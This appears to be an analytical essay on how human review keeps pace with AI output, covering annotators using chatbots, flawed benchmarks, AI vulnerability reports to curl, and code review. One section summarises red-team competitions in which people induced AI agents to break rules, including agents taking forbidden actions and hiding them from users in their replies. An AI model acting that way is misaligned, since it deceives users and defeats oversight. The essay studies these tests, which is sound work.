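Many annotators have a strong reason to use AI, especially if they are paid per task or work against a timer. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. The task suited AI unusually well, so the share may have been lower for simple ratings at the time. Models have since become far better at rating too. Banning AI use doesn't always work, as the survey of ICML reviewers showed.

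HelpSteer3-Preference annotators could search the web but not use language models, and both companies took steps to enforce this. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers higher when used as a judge. An annotator who uses a chatbot to judge answers could introduce the same bias into data that the developer believes came from humans.

AI use also makes annotators' errors less independent. Suppose a share s of annotators copy their verdicts from the same model, the rest work independently, and the model makes mistakes as often as a person does. Two randomly chosen annotators both copy the model with probability s², and they then make exactly the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors is therefore

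r = s²

At 33%, r is about 0.11, and at 46% it is about 0.21. The effective number of readers can't exceed 1/r, so even a thousand annotators would be worth at most about nine independent ones in the first case and five in the second. These estimates are too low if people use different models or correct the model's output, and too high if those who work without AI also share errors.

Ordinary quality checks can worsen the problem of annotators copying answers from AI models. Annotators who copy the same model agree with one another, so a company that removes people with low agreement will tend to keep the copiers and drop some people who did the work themselves. Seeded items with known answers expose copying only if the model gets them wrong, so a company could include items that popular chatbots are known to fail and look for annotators who make the same mistakes.

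### Flaws in expert-checked benchmarks

Experts also make mistakes when they write and check tests. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, contains 2,500 difficult questions from specialists. That July, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong, an estimate that *HLE-Verified* (2026) cites. The exam's organisers later put disagreement among experts at about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions.

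According to FutureHouse, reviewers didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The selection process also raised the share of faulty questions, because the organisers kept only questions that leading AI models had failed, and a model will usually be marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers, and the models fail all of those and 20% of the sound ones. The organisers would keep 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so the error rate would rise from 5% to 21% before anyone reviewed them.

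*HLE-Verified* corrects many of the questions and sets aside others whose answers remain in dispute. Qualified people have looked at the disputed questions and still can't settle them, so the number of reviewers isn't the only limit.

The programming benchmark SWE-bench shows that several careful readers can miss the same flaws. It gives a model a description of a real software problem and runs automated tests on the model's solution. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI hired 93 developers to check 1,699 of the problems (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The company's engineers first labelled 50 problems themselves and used them to test applicants, who received detailed feedback during training.

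Three developers checked each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious flaw. This rule removed 68.3% of the problems. OpenAI selected 500 of the rest for the new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group, was later confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 were flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any flaw they reported. In one problem, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

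The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult, not to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

Those 82 problems also give a rough idea of how often the original developers missed the same flaws. They had discarded about 1,160 problems. Even if all of those were flawed, the three developers together had missed at least 82 of 1,242 flawed problems, or 6.6%. If three independent readers each missed 20% of flawed problems, all three would miss only 0.8%, or about ten problems. For independent readers to all miss 6.6%, each would have to miss about 40%. Either the developers were individually much less reliable than their training suggests, or they tended to miss the same flaws.

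The developers probably missed many of the same problems, because they all used the same instructions and none had seen dozens of failed attempts by a strong model. It is much easier to notice that a test requires a hidden function name after a correct solution has failed for that reason. The later engineers may also have applied a stricter standard, which would explain part of the difference.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The company withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

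An audit that starts with the problems models fail is efficient, but it misses tests that are too lenient, because models pass them. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, in which the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required behaviour. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve later found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, so it has an interest in the result, and it used an AI judge to decide which solutions were correct. But it drew its 30 tasks at random, so it could find tests that were too lenient as well as too strict.

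## Red teams and vulnerability reports

A red team chooses where to look for failures, whereas moderators and annotators mostly judge items that someone else has selected. Someone then has to decide whether each failure the red team reports is real, new and serious. Software developers have to do the same work when people report vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, in the code they maintain.

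More searchers find more failures, but reports pile up faster than different failures do. If a system has K flaws and each of n searchers independently finds any given flaw with probability p, they send in n × p × K reports on average. The number of different flaws in those reports is

K × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

If each searcher independently has a 10% chance of finding each of 100 flaws, ten searchers will send, on average, 100 reports covering about 65 flaws. Twenty searchers will send 200 reports covering about 88, so the judges must read twice as many reports to learn of about 23 more flaws.

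A judge has to read a duplicate report to recognise it, and has to compare it with a growing list of earlier ones. Duplicates are more common when searchers use the same tool, because they tend to find the same flaws. If 20 searchers each reported the same ten flaws, the judges would receive 200 reports.

### Four red-team exercises

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise in which Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from AI assistants. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of attempts succeeded, an average of roughly 42 per worker. About 50 workers made some 80% of the attempts, so the size of a red team is a poor predictor of how much work it creates for judges.

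Three reviewers then read 1,000 of the attempts. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Attackers therefore seem to have judged their own attempts a little differently than the reviewers did. The researchers had let participants decide what counted as harmful, and they doubted that crowdworkers could assess answers about weapons or chemistry. Having three people judge every attempt would have produced almost 117,000 judgments, many of them in conflict.

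The public exercise at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023 had far more people and far fewer items to grade. The 2,244 participants exchanged over 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that they had 50 minutes to attempt tasks from a board of 21, and that seven judges scored their submissions. ITPro Today counted 2,702 submissions, about one for every 61 messages.

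Success depended heavily on the task. Judges accepted 76% of submitted attempts to get faulty mathematics out of a chatbot, the easiest topic, and 45% of attempts to get false legal information. Even if they had accepted 76% of all submissions, participants would have averaged less than one confirmed failure each.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. More than 62,000 succeeded. AI systems made the initial judgments, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute were available for appeals. This kept the human workload manageable, but participants had no reason to appeal when an attempt was wrongly accepted, so appeals probably corrected wrongful rejections much more often. The organisers later used a stricter AI judge to filter attacks for a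 benchmark.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which the attackers did some of the sorting. The 464 participants saw an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI model scored whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. The judges accepted 8,648 submissions.

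The 20 reviewers in the earlier examples would have needed 47 working days to judge those submissions and 189 to judge every attempt. Automated grading avoids that work, but if the judges wrongly passed just 2% of failed submissions and rejected no real successes, about 1,200 of the 8,648 passes would be false.

The count also includes many near-repeats. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and task, but a copy with one word changed still counted as new. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks, so the 8,648 successes may come from a much smaller number of underlying weaknesses. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants evidently hadn't run out of attacks that worked, although they may have stopped finding new weaknesses long before the end.

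| Exercise | Participants | Attempts or submissions | Counted successes | Successes per participant | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 attempts | about 13,600 | about 42 | Attackers rated themselves; three reviewers rechecked 1,000 |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 2,702 submissions | at most about 2,050 | below 1 | Seven judges |
| Agent competition, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | over 62,000 | about 31 | AI first, human experts on appeal |
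| Competition reported in 2026 | 464 | 67,634 submissions from 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | about 19 | Programs and an AI model |

The exercises in the table differ too much for their figures to show a growth trend. DEF CON contestants had less than an hour, while the 2025 competition ran for four weeks and offered $171,800 in prizes. The targets ranged from early chatbots to agents that could use tools, and each exercise defined success differently. Grading did change with the number of attempts. Seven people could score 2,702 submissions, but nobody tried to have people score 1.8 million attempts.

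Microsoft's red team also divides the work between software and people, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team uses software to send large numbers of attacks and score the responses, which covers more risks than people could test by hand. People decide which risks matter for a product. They judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine, harms that depend on language or culture, and replies to users in distress.

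Qualified judges are often hardest to find for the cases that still need a person, as Anthropic found with its crowdworkers. Automating the easy judgments therefore saves a lot of time but does little to relieve a shortage of chemists. AI judges have improved since early 2025, so fewer cases may need a person now.

### How AI-written reports reached curl

Open-source projects have less control over their workload than competition organisers, because anyone can report a vulnerability at any time. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a data-transfer tool and software library with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, often publishes accounts of the reports it receives.

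*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that seven experienced maintainers handled three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Assessing a report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer.

Many reports at the time were AI-written junk about flaws that didn't exist. The project paid for confirmed vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit reports in the hope of being paid. LWN says Stenberg asked reporters to declare any use of AI, banned offenders and publicly shamed some of them. People stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and a banned user could open a new account the next day. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

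Junk reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April, submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Ending the payments can't fully explain the better quality, because AI models also improved during those months. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

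Valid vulnerability reports take longer to handle than junk. Maintainers can often dismiss an invented flaw quickly, but they have to confirm a real one, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Suppose a junk report takes an hour and a valid one takes six. If a team goes from four reports a week, three of them junk, to eight valid ones, its weekly work rises from nine hours to 48.

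In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg put the rate of security reports at four to five times that of 2024 and described spending almost every day on them. The load was worse in October. His *Daniel's week* email of October 24 mentions about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days after it. If each report needed four hours of work in total, ten a day would take 40 hours, nearly all the time that seven people working six hours a day would have.

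curl responded by changing who could help. From October 26 the project asked reporters to post minor and moderate vulnerabilities publicly, keeping only the most serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but hopes that more people will share the load. Dismissing minor vulnerabilities wasn't an option, because reporters could appeal and another body would then issue the official record.

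Volunteers did come forward, often with help from AI. By late November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any previous year. Stenberg was spending more time than before reviewing their changes, according to the *Daniel's week* email of November 21, 2026. With the new contributors, the project could fix more bugs, but someone who knew the code well still had to approve the fixes.

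### What 45 findings turned out to be

In November curl received a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that uses AI to search important open-source projects. curl had signed up for it, and nobody had reviewed the findings before they arrived. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
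| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The AI was right that something needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but the maintainers classed only five of those as vulnerabilities and the other 36 as bugs. They had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, and more of the 36 might have qualified under the old one.

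Many of the flaws appear only with combinations of options that no real user is likely to try. An AI can keep producing such combinations almost indefinitely, so a correct finding may not be worth a maintainer's time. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought flaws were too readily described as security problems, and he suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

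Eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed on November 18. The *Daniel's week* email of December 5, 2026 reports that another 25 findings had arrived by then, and that the maintainers postponed all of them until after their next release. They already had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish with that release.

### How people check Anthropic's findings

OSS Scanner skips a step that Anthropic normally takes before it reports a vulnerability. Since spring 2026, Anthropic has used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and it pays six outside security firms to check the results. Their staff reproduce each problem and reassess its severity. Someone then looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

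Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals for May, and Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) those for November:

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid in that review | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
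| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The firms' coverage rose from 8% of candidates to 17%. But the number of unreviewed candidates grew by half, from about 21,100 to 31,600, because the models found about 640 a week and the firms reviewed about 190. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog even if the models found nothing else. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) also names human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck.

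Anthropic prioritises the most serious candidates, so the backlog is probably less dangerous on average than the findings already reviewed, and the 94% validity rate among reviewed findings may not hold for the rest. The firms also answered a narrower question than curl's maintainers did, because "valid" includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Reviewers confirmed the model's severity ratings less often than the flaws themselves. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical by May, reviewers considered 91% real but only 62% high or critical.

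Even confirmed findings can wait to be reported and patched. By November Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that the firms judged valid. That left up to 4,147 unreported, although some of those were duplicates of known flaws. Maintainers had also received 4,458 reports for which Anthropic knew of no patch. That number includes recent reports, false alarms and repairs that Anthropic hadn't noticed. Still, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down as early as May.

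More security firms would therefore shorten the queue for review but lengthen the queue for repairs. Between May and November, maintainers received about 150 reports a week, and Anthropic recorded about 23 patches a week. Doubling the firms' reviewers would do little for users unless maintainers could also repair flaws faster.

Anthropic often bypasses the firms, and sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request. Maintainers get the information sooner this way but have to check it themselves, so Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

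### Better reports and automated checks

AI also reduces the work that each report creates. A reporter used to need a lot of skill to write a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the flaw. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) observes that AI now often produces a good one after a prompt or two. A maintainer can run it and quickly see whether the claimed problem occurs, which settles one of the judge's questions. All 45 OSS Scanner findings came with reproducers. Many also came with proposed patches, and a few of those patches were almost exactly what curl needed.

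Some of the saving is lost because the reports are so long. Stenberg complains that they are hundreds of lines long and repetitive, and prefers those that begin with a short explanation written by a person. This should be one of the easier problems to fix, since a project can require a summary.

Organisations that repair their own code seem to benefit much more than volunteer projects. Companies used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure. They patched about 700 a week, compared with about 23 known patches a week in the open-source programme. The flaws may have been easier to fix and the counts aren't strictly comparable, but a thirtyfold difference suggests that handovers between organisations cause much of the delay. Mozilla, which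 has paid staff, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview.

AI can also triage reports by running reproducers, grouping likely duplicates and putting the most serious cases first. If confirming that a flaw exists takes half of a maintainer's time on a report, automating that step completely would let the same team handle twice as many reports. That would be a large gain, but curl's reports had already increased four- or fivefold between 2024 and May 2026.

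Automated reproduction helps less with judging severity, because a program can trigger harmless flaws. Stenberg finds that AI is still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, and adds that human reporters are too. Proposed patches also need checking. In the one OSS Scanner finding that was completely wrong, the AI had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

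## Code review since AI began writing most of the code

Code review has become the best-measured case of people checking AI output. The systems that store code also record who proposed each change, when a colleague first commented and when someone approved it. Researchers can therefore study thousands of reviewers without setting up an experiment.

### From lines of code to published software

Code passes through several stages before anyone uses it. A developer writes lines of code, saves related changes as a commit, and groups commits into a pull request for colleagues to review. Once they approve it, the developer merges the change into the main program, and the project later publishes a numbered version, called a release. If people limit how fast software gets finished, AI should increase the counts from early stages, such as lines written, much more than the counts from late stages,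 such as releases.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, the dominant code-hosting website. They studied three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Local agents edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request.

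Developers often adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, so comparing their activity before and after adoption would overstate the tool's effect. To avoid this, the researchers paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and submitted a pull request on the matching date. They took the second developer's data from exactly one year earlier, because a control group from the same year might have included people who used AI privately. They then compared how each person's weekly activity changed relative to that person's earlier average. When they applied the same method to two products that don't use AI, they found very small effects, which suggests that busy periods don't explain the results.

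| | Local agents | All three generations together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Pull requests submitted | +65% | about +150% |
| Releases | +20% | +30% |

The last column adds the effects of autocomplete and autonomous agents to those of local agents. With all three, commits rose by 180% and the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%. In every column, most of the gain disappears before release.

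These percentages are averages across developers, not growth in total output. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. AI had larger effects on less active developers, so total output probably grew by less than the percentages in the table.

The release figures cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, so they exclude anyone AI helped to publish for the first time. Data from app marketplaces partly fill this gap. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

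Demirer and colleagues summarise the losses between stages with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, extra code is useless without extra human effort. If it is above 1, enough code can make up for almost any shortage of effort. They estimate σ at 0.25.

In their model, suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while people put the same effort into the next stage. Output at the next stage is then multiplied by

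[θ × A^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − θ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ measures how heavily the next stage depends on what it receives. If θ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If people's effort doubled along with the code, output would double too.

This estimate covers all human effort after the code is written, not just review. For local agents, the largest drop, from 741% to 65%, comes before a colleague has looked at the pull request. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code that does the same job, and developers need time to check what an agent has written. Later, someone has to decide what is worth releasing. The study is good evidence that AI speeds up coding much more than it speeds up the production of finished software, but researchers have to measure review itself to find out how much of the gap is due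 to review.

### What happened to review inside companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineers are doing. The records cover code changes, assigned tasks, calendars and each firm's AI tools. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because legal and security approval took longer at some, so the two economists could compare firms that had adopted AI with firms that hadn't yet.

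Their results have changed as the data have grown. A preliminary version covered 500 companies and found no significant increase in features shipped, according to Jellyfish. In the August 2026 version, which covered 718 firms and ran to March, AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, as Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) also notes, and runs to August. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main estimates for firms that adopted agents:

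| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Length of the active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

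Review labour grew almost exactly as fast as the number of lines of code, so reviewers at these firms don't seem to have resorted to skimming. They also wrote more comments on each change. Woodruff, who writes about software design, had argued two days earlier that most teams handle the extra code by approving changes without reading them, but he withdrew the claim after seeing these figures.

But the queue still grew. If approvals kept pace with submissions, Little's law implies that the number of pull requests awaiting approval more than doubled (1.357 × 1.561). This can happen without a dramatic shortage of reviewers. In the simple formula for one reviewer, waits become 60% longer when utilisation rises from 80% to about 86%.

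Much of the extra review time probably came from engineers who were writing less code. If they had previously spent about twice as long coding as reviewing, the fall in coding time and the rise in review time cancel out. A firm can gain reviewers this way with little extra hiring, much as conferences recruit reviewers from among their authors, but only while its engineers still have coding time to give up.

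In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed tasks, but their November estimate is above 12%. Newer agents may be starting to help firms finish more work, although the set of firms studied also changed between the two estimates.

The number of bug reports stayed flat, which is also good news because the same developers were submitting many more changes. However, bug reports don't measure how often a service fails, and Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on that. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, and that engineer's employer now requires a senior colleague to approve such code. Some bugs also take months to appear, and the same engineers then have to fix them.

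Chen and Stratton also used their model to project output to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The exact numbers in a five-year projection about AI deserve little confidence, but the gap between these two shows why managers will want faster approvals.

Woodruff worries that companies will get faster approvals by having people read less. The time to approval falls whether reviewers understand changes more quickly or stop trying to understand them, so a manager who tracks only that number can't tell which has happened. A company could check by seeding a few pull requests with known bugs, blocking them from merging, and comparing how many bugs reviewers catch before and after approvals speed up.

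### Why new reviewers take time to help

In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that companies can't remove the bottleneck by hiring, because a firm's review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of its software.

Suppose a company has 100 engineers and a program with ten parts, each of which ten people know well. If agents double the number of changes to the payment system, the ten people who know it have to review them. The other 90 may have spare time, but they could miss a change that breaks something elsewhere in the payment code. Hiring five more engineers wouldn't help much at first either, because of the training problem Brooks described. Changes also wait longer for review because the team is split into small queues.

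AI may also leave engineers less familiar with the code. Engineers used to learn a part of the program by writing it, but someone who asks an agent for a change may know the result only from reading it, or not at all. Review then becomes one of the main ways to learn the code. A company could spread this knowledge by adding a newcomer as a second reader, but then two people read each change when one might have been enough.

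The argument against hiring is slightly overstated, however. The 82.8% figure partly reflects how companies assign reviews, since they often send a change to whoever last worked on the same files. It doesn't measure who else could review the change or how many more bugs an unfamiliar reviewer would miss. AI can also explain an unfamiliar part of a program in minutes, which should make newcomers useful sooner. Hiring probably helps, but only after a delay that depends on how complicated the code is and how much time experienced colleagues have for teaching.

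### How much code merges unread

Chen and Stratton's picture of careful reviewers conflicts with some data from companies that sell engineering tools. In 2025 Faros AI, an analytics vendor like Jellyfish, studied more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). The average pull request was 154% larger, review took 91% longer, and bugs rose by 9%.

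NetForemost's *The Bottleneck Didn't Disappear, It Just Changed Its Address* cites Faros's 2026 report, which covers 22,000 developers. With heavy AI use, the median review took 441% longer, and 31% more pull requests merged with no human review.

The 31% rise could be in the number of pull requests merged without review or in their share of all merges. Suppose 10 of every 100 merged pull requests used to go unreviewed, and total merges then rose by 98%, as in the 2025 data. If the number rose by 31%, about 13 of 198 merges would now be unreviewed, and the share would have fallen to 6.6%. If the share rose by 31%, it would now be 13.1%, or about 26 of 198 merges. More unreviewed code enters the program in both cases, but people have become less likely to review a given change only in the second.

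Woodruff suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. Even if they are, this doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ, because Faros's customers pay for analytics too. The results more likely differ because the studies made different comparisons. Chen and Stratton measured what happened when a whole firm adopted agents, relative to other firms over the same period. Faros compared heavier with lighter AI use, and teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as working on newer products with looser rules. Chen and Stratton's design is therefore much more convincing for estimating AI's effect on a typical firm. But a firm-wide average dilutes effects in the teams where agents write most of the code, and the Faros figures could be an early sign of trouble in those teams.

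Both could also be right about the same company. If the company merges trivial changes automatically and its engineers review the rest more carefully, the number of unread changes and the effort per review both rise.

NetForemost also cites figures from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, while the median team's throughput on the main branch, where finished code goes, fell by 7%. The first figure is an average and the second a median, so a few teams with enormous output could have raised the average while the typical team hardly changed. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a huge amount of code is piling up before merging.

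Some evidence from outside the vendors also points to lighter reading. At the company He and colleagues studied, more human approvals came without comment as the load grew. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, even though pull request descriptions were 76.8% longer and developers did somewhat more testing.

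Awan found the same changes in reviewing among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity, so he attributes them to wider trends in software development. But some of those developers may have used AI without leaving a trace, in which case the comparison would hide part of AI's effect. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their control group from the year before.

### AI reviewers alongside human ones

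An obvious remedy is to have AI review the code too. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had adopted AI review tools by November, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments.

Developers' accounts also suggest that the tools haven't solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) presents a Microsoft survey of 2,590 developers. The researchers asked whether and how often people had used AI for review or seen AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing. They tested whether any of these measures was associated with less difficulty handling the volume of reviews, or with a smaller increase in difficulty since AI began helping to write code. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty.

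Low use doesn't explain this. Among respondents, 93% had seen an AI bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. About two-thirds of all respondents (80% of those users) used it at least half the time.

AI review could still be saving people a lot of time. Developers with the most to review have the strongest reason to use it, so heavy users might report as much difficulty as light users even if the tool helps them. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so there was almost no comparison group. An experiment that gave the tool to randomly chosen teams would be much more informative.

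The benefit is small partly because someone has to check the AI's comments too. One interviewee sometimes verified a comment by its location in the code. Checking ten comments at a minute each wastes ten minutes unless some of them reveal a real problem or save the reviewer from looking for one. Interviewees' experiences varied, and some found the comments unhelpful.

A tool that advises reviewers saves time only if it lets them safely read less. To save more time, a company has to let some changes through without a person reading them.

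### How Meta approves low-risk changes

Meta built a system called RADAR to automate the review of low-risk code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs, Meta's name for pull requests, rose by 51% per developer in a year. The amount of code in each diff that a person submitted and merged slightly more than doubled. If both figures apply to the same developers, each one now produces about three times as much code for others to review. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

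RADAR first checks whether a diff is eligible, and the rules depend on who or what wrote it. Some programs make one fully specified change in many places, such as replacing an old command with a new one. Engineers review such a program once, and RADAR then accepts its diffs without an AI review of each. AI-written changes can vary from one diff to the next, so each diff has to pass further checks.

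Many AI-written diffs come from RACER, another Meta tool, which follows prepared instructions called runbooks for chores such as removing unused code. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. People must also have reversed or rejected few of its changes, and it must have enough merged changes to make its record meaningful. Meta limits how many diffs each runbook can merge in a day, with a maximum of 2,000 even for a runbook with an excellent record.

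The rules for human authors are stricter. The author needs enough experience and responsibility for the code, and the diff can't touch certain sensitive areas, including code that falls under financial reporting law. A diff that a reviewer has already rejected isn't eligible either.

A machine-learning model then gives the diff a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to cause a production incident, and ranks it against other diffs. By default, a human-written diff must be among the safest 5%. Diffs from most runbooks must be among the safest 20%, while those from runbooks with strong records need only be in the safest half. RADAR also applies simple rules, such as limits based on which files a diff changes.

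A language model then reads the diff and sorts every change into categories. Formatting, documentation and extra tests are among the categories that count as safe. Every change must fall into a safe category, and the model must be at least 8 out of 10 confident. The diff goes back to people if there is even one warning sign, such as a possible logic error, a security weakness or high complexity. Automatic checks with fixed rules must also pass before the diff merges.

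By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and merged more than 331,000 of them, and it was handling over 25,000 a day. The diffs it merged were reversed a third as often as others and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a diff fell by over 330%. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that the median was over 330% longer for diffs with human review.

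RADAR chooses the diffs that are least likely to fail, so its low reversal rate doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do. Suppose people would later reverse 1% of low-risk diffs and 5% of high-risk diffs after human review. RADAR then takes over the low-risk diffs and lets through more faults, so people reverse 1.67% of them. RADAR's rate is a third of the 5% rate for the diffs that humans still review, even though it's two-thirds higher than the 1% rate if humans had reviewed the same diffs.

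Selection could also help explain why the gap is so much larger for production incidents than for reversals. Meta designed the risk score mainly to predict incidents, and one incident in 60 days is enough to disqualify a runbook. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the score flags the riskiest 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at less than half the average rate even if the review step added nothing.

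Meta could compare the two kinds of review by randomly sending human reviewers some of the diffs that RADAR would otherwise approve, then counting reversals and incidents in both groups. Incidents are rare, so the test might need many thousands of diffs, but RADAR handles that many in a day.

But a company may not need RADAR to be as good as people. If unread low-risk changes cause few incidents, reviewers' time is better used elsewhere, and Meta can suspend automation for any source that causes problems. As with automated moderation, RADAR saves less time than one would expect from the number of diffs it handles, because it often handles diffs that are quick to review. Reviewers will also appear slower and less accurate because the diffs left for them are harder.

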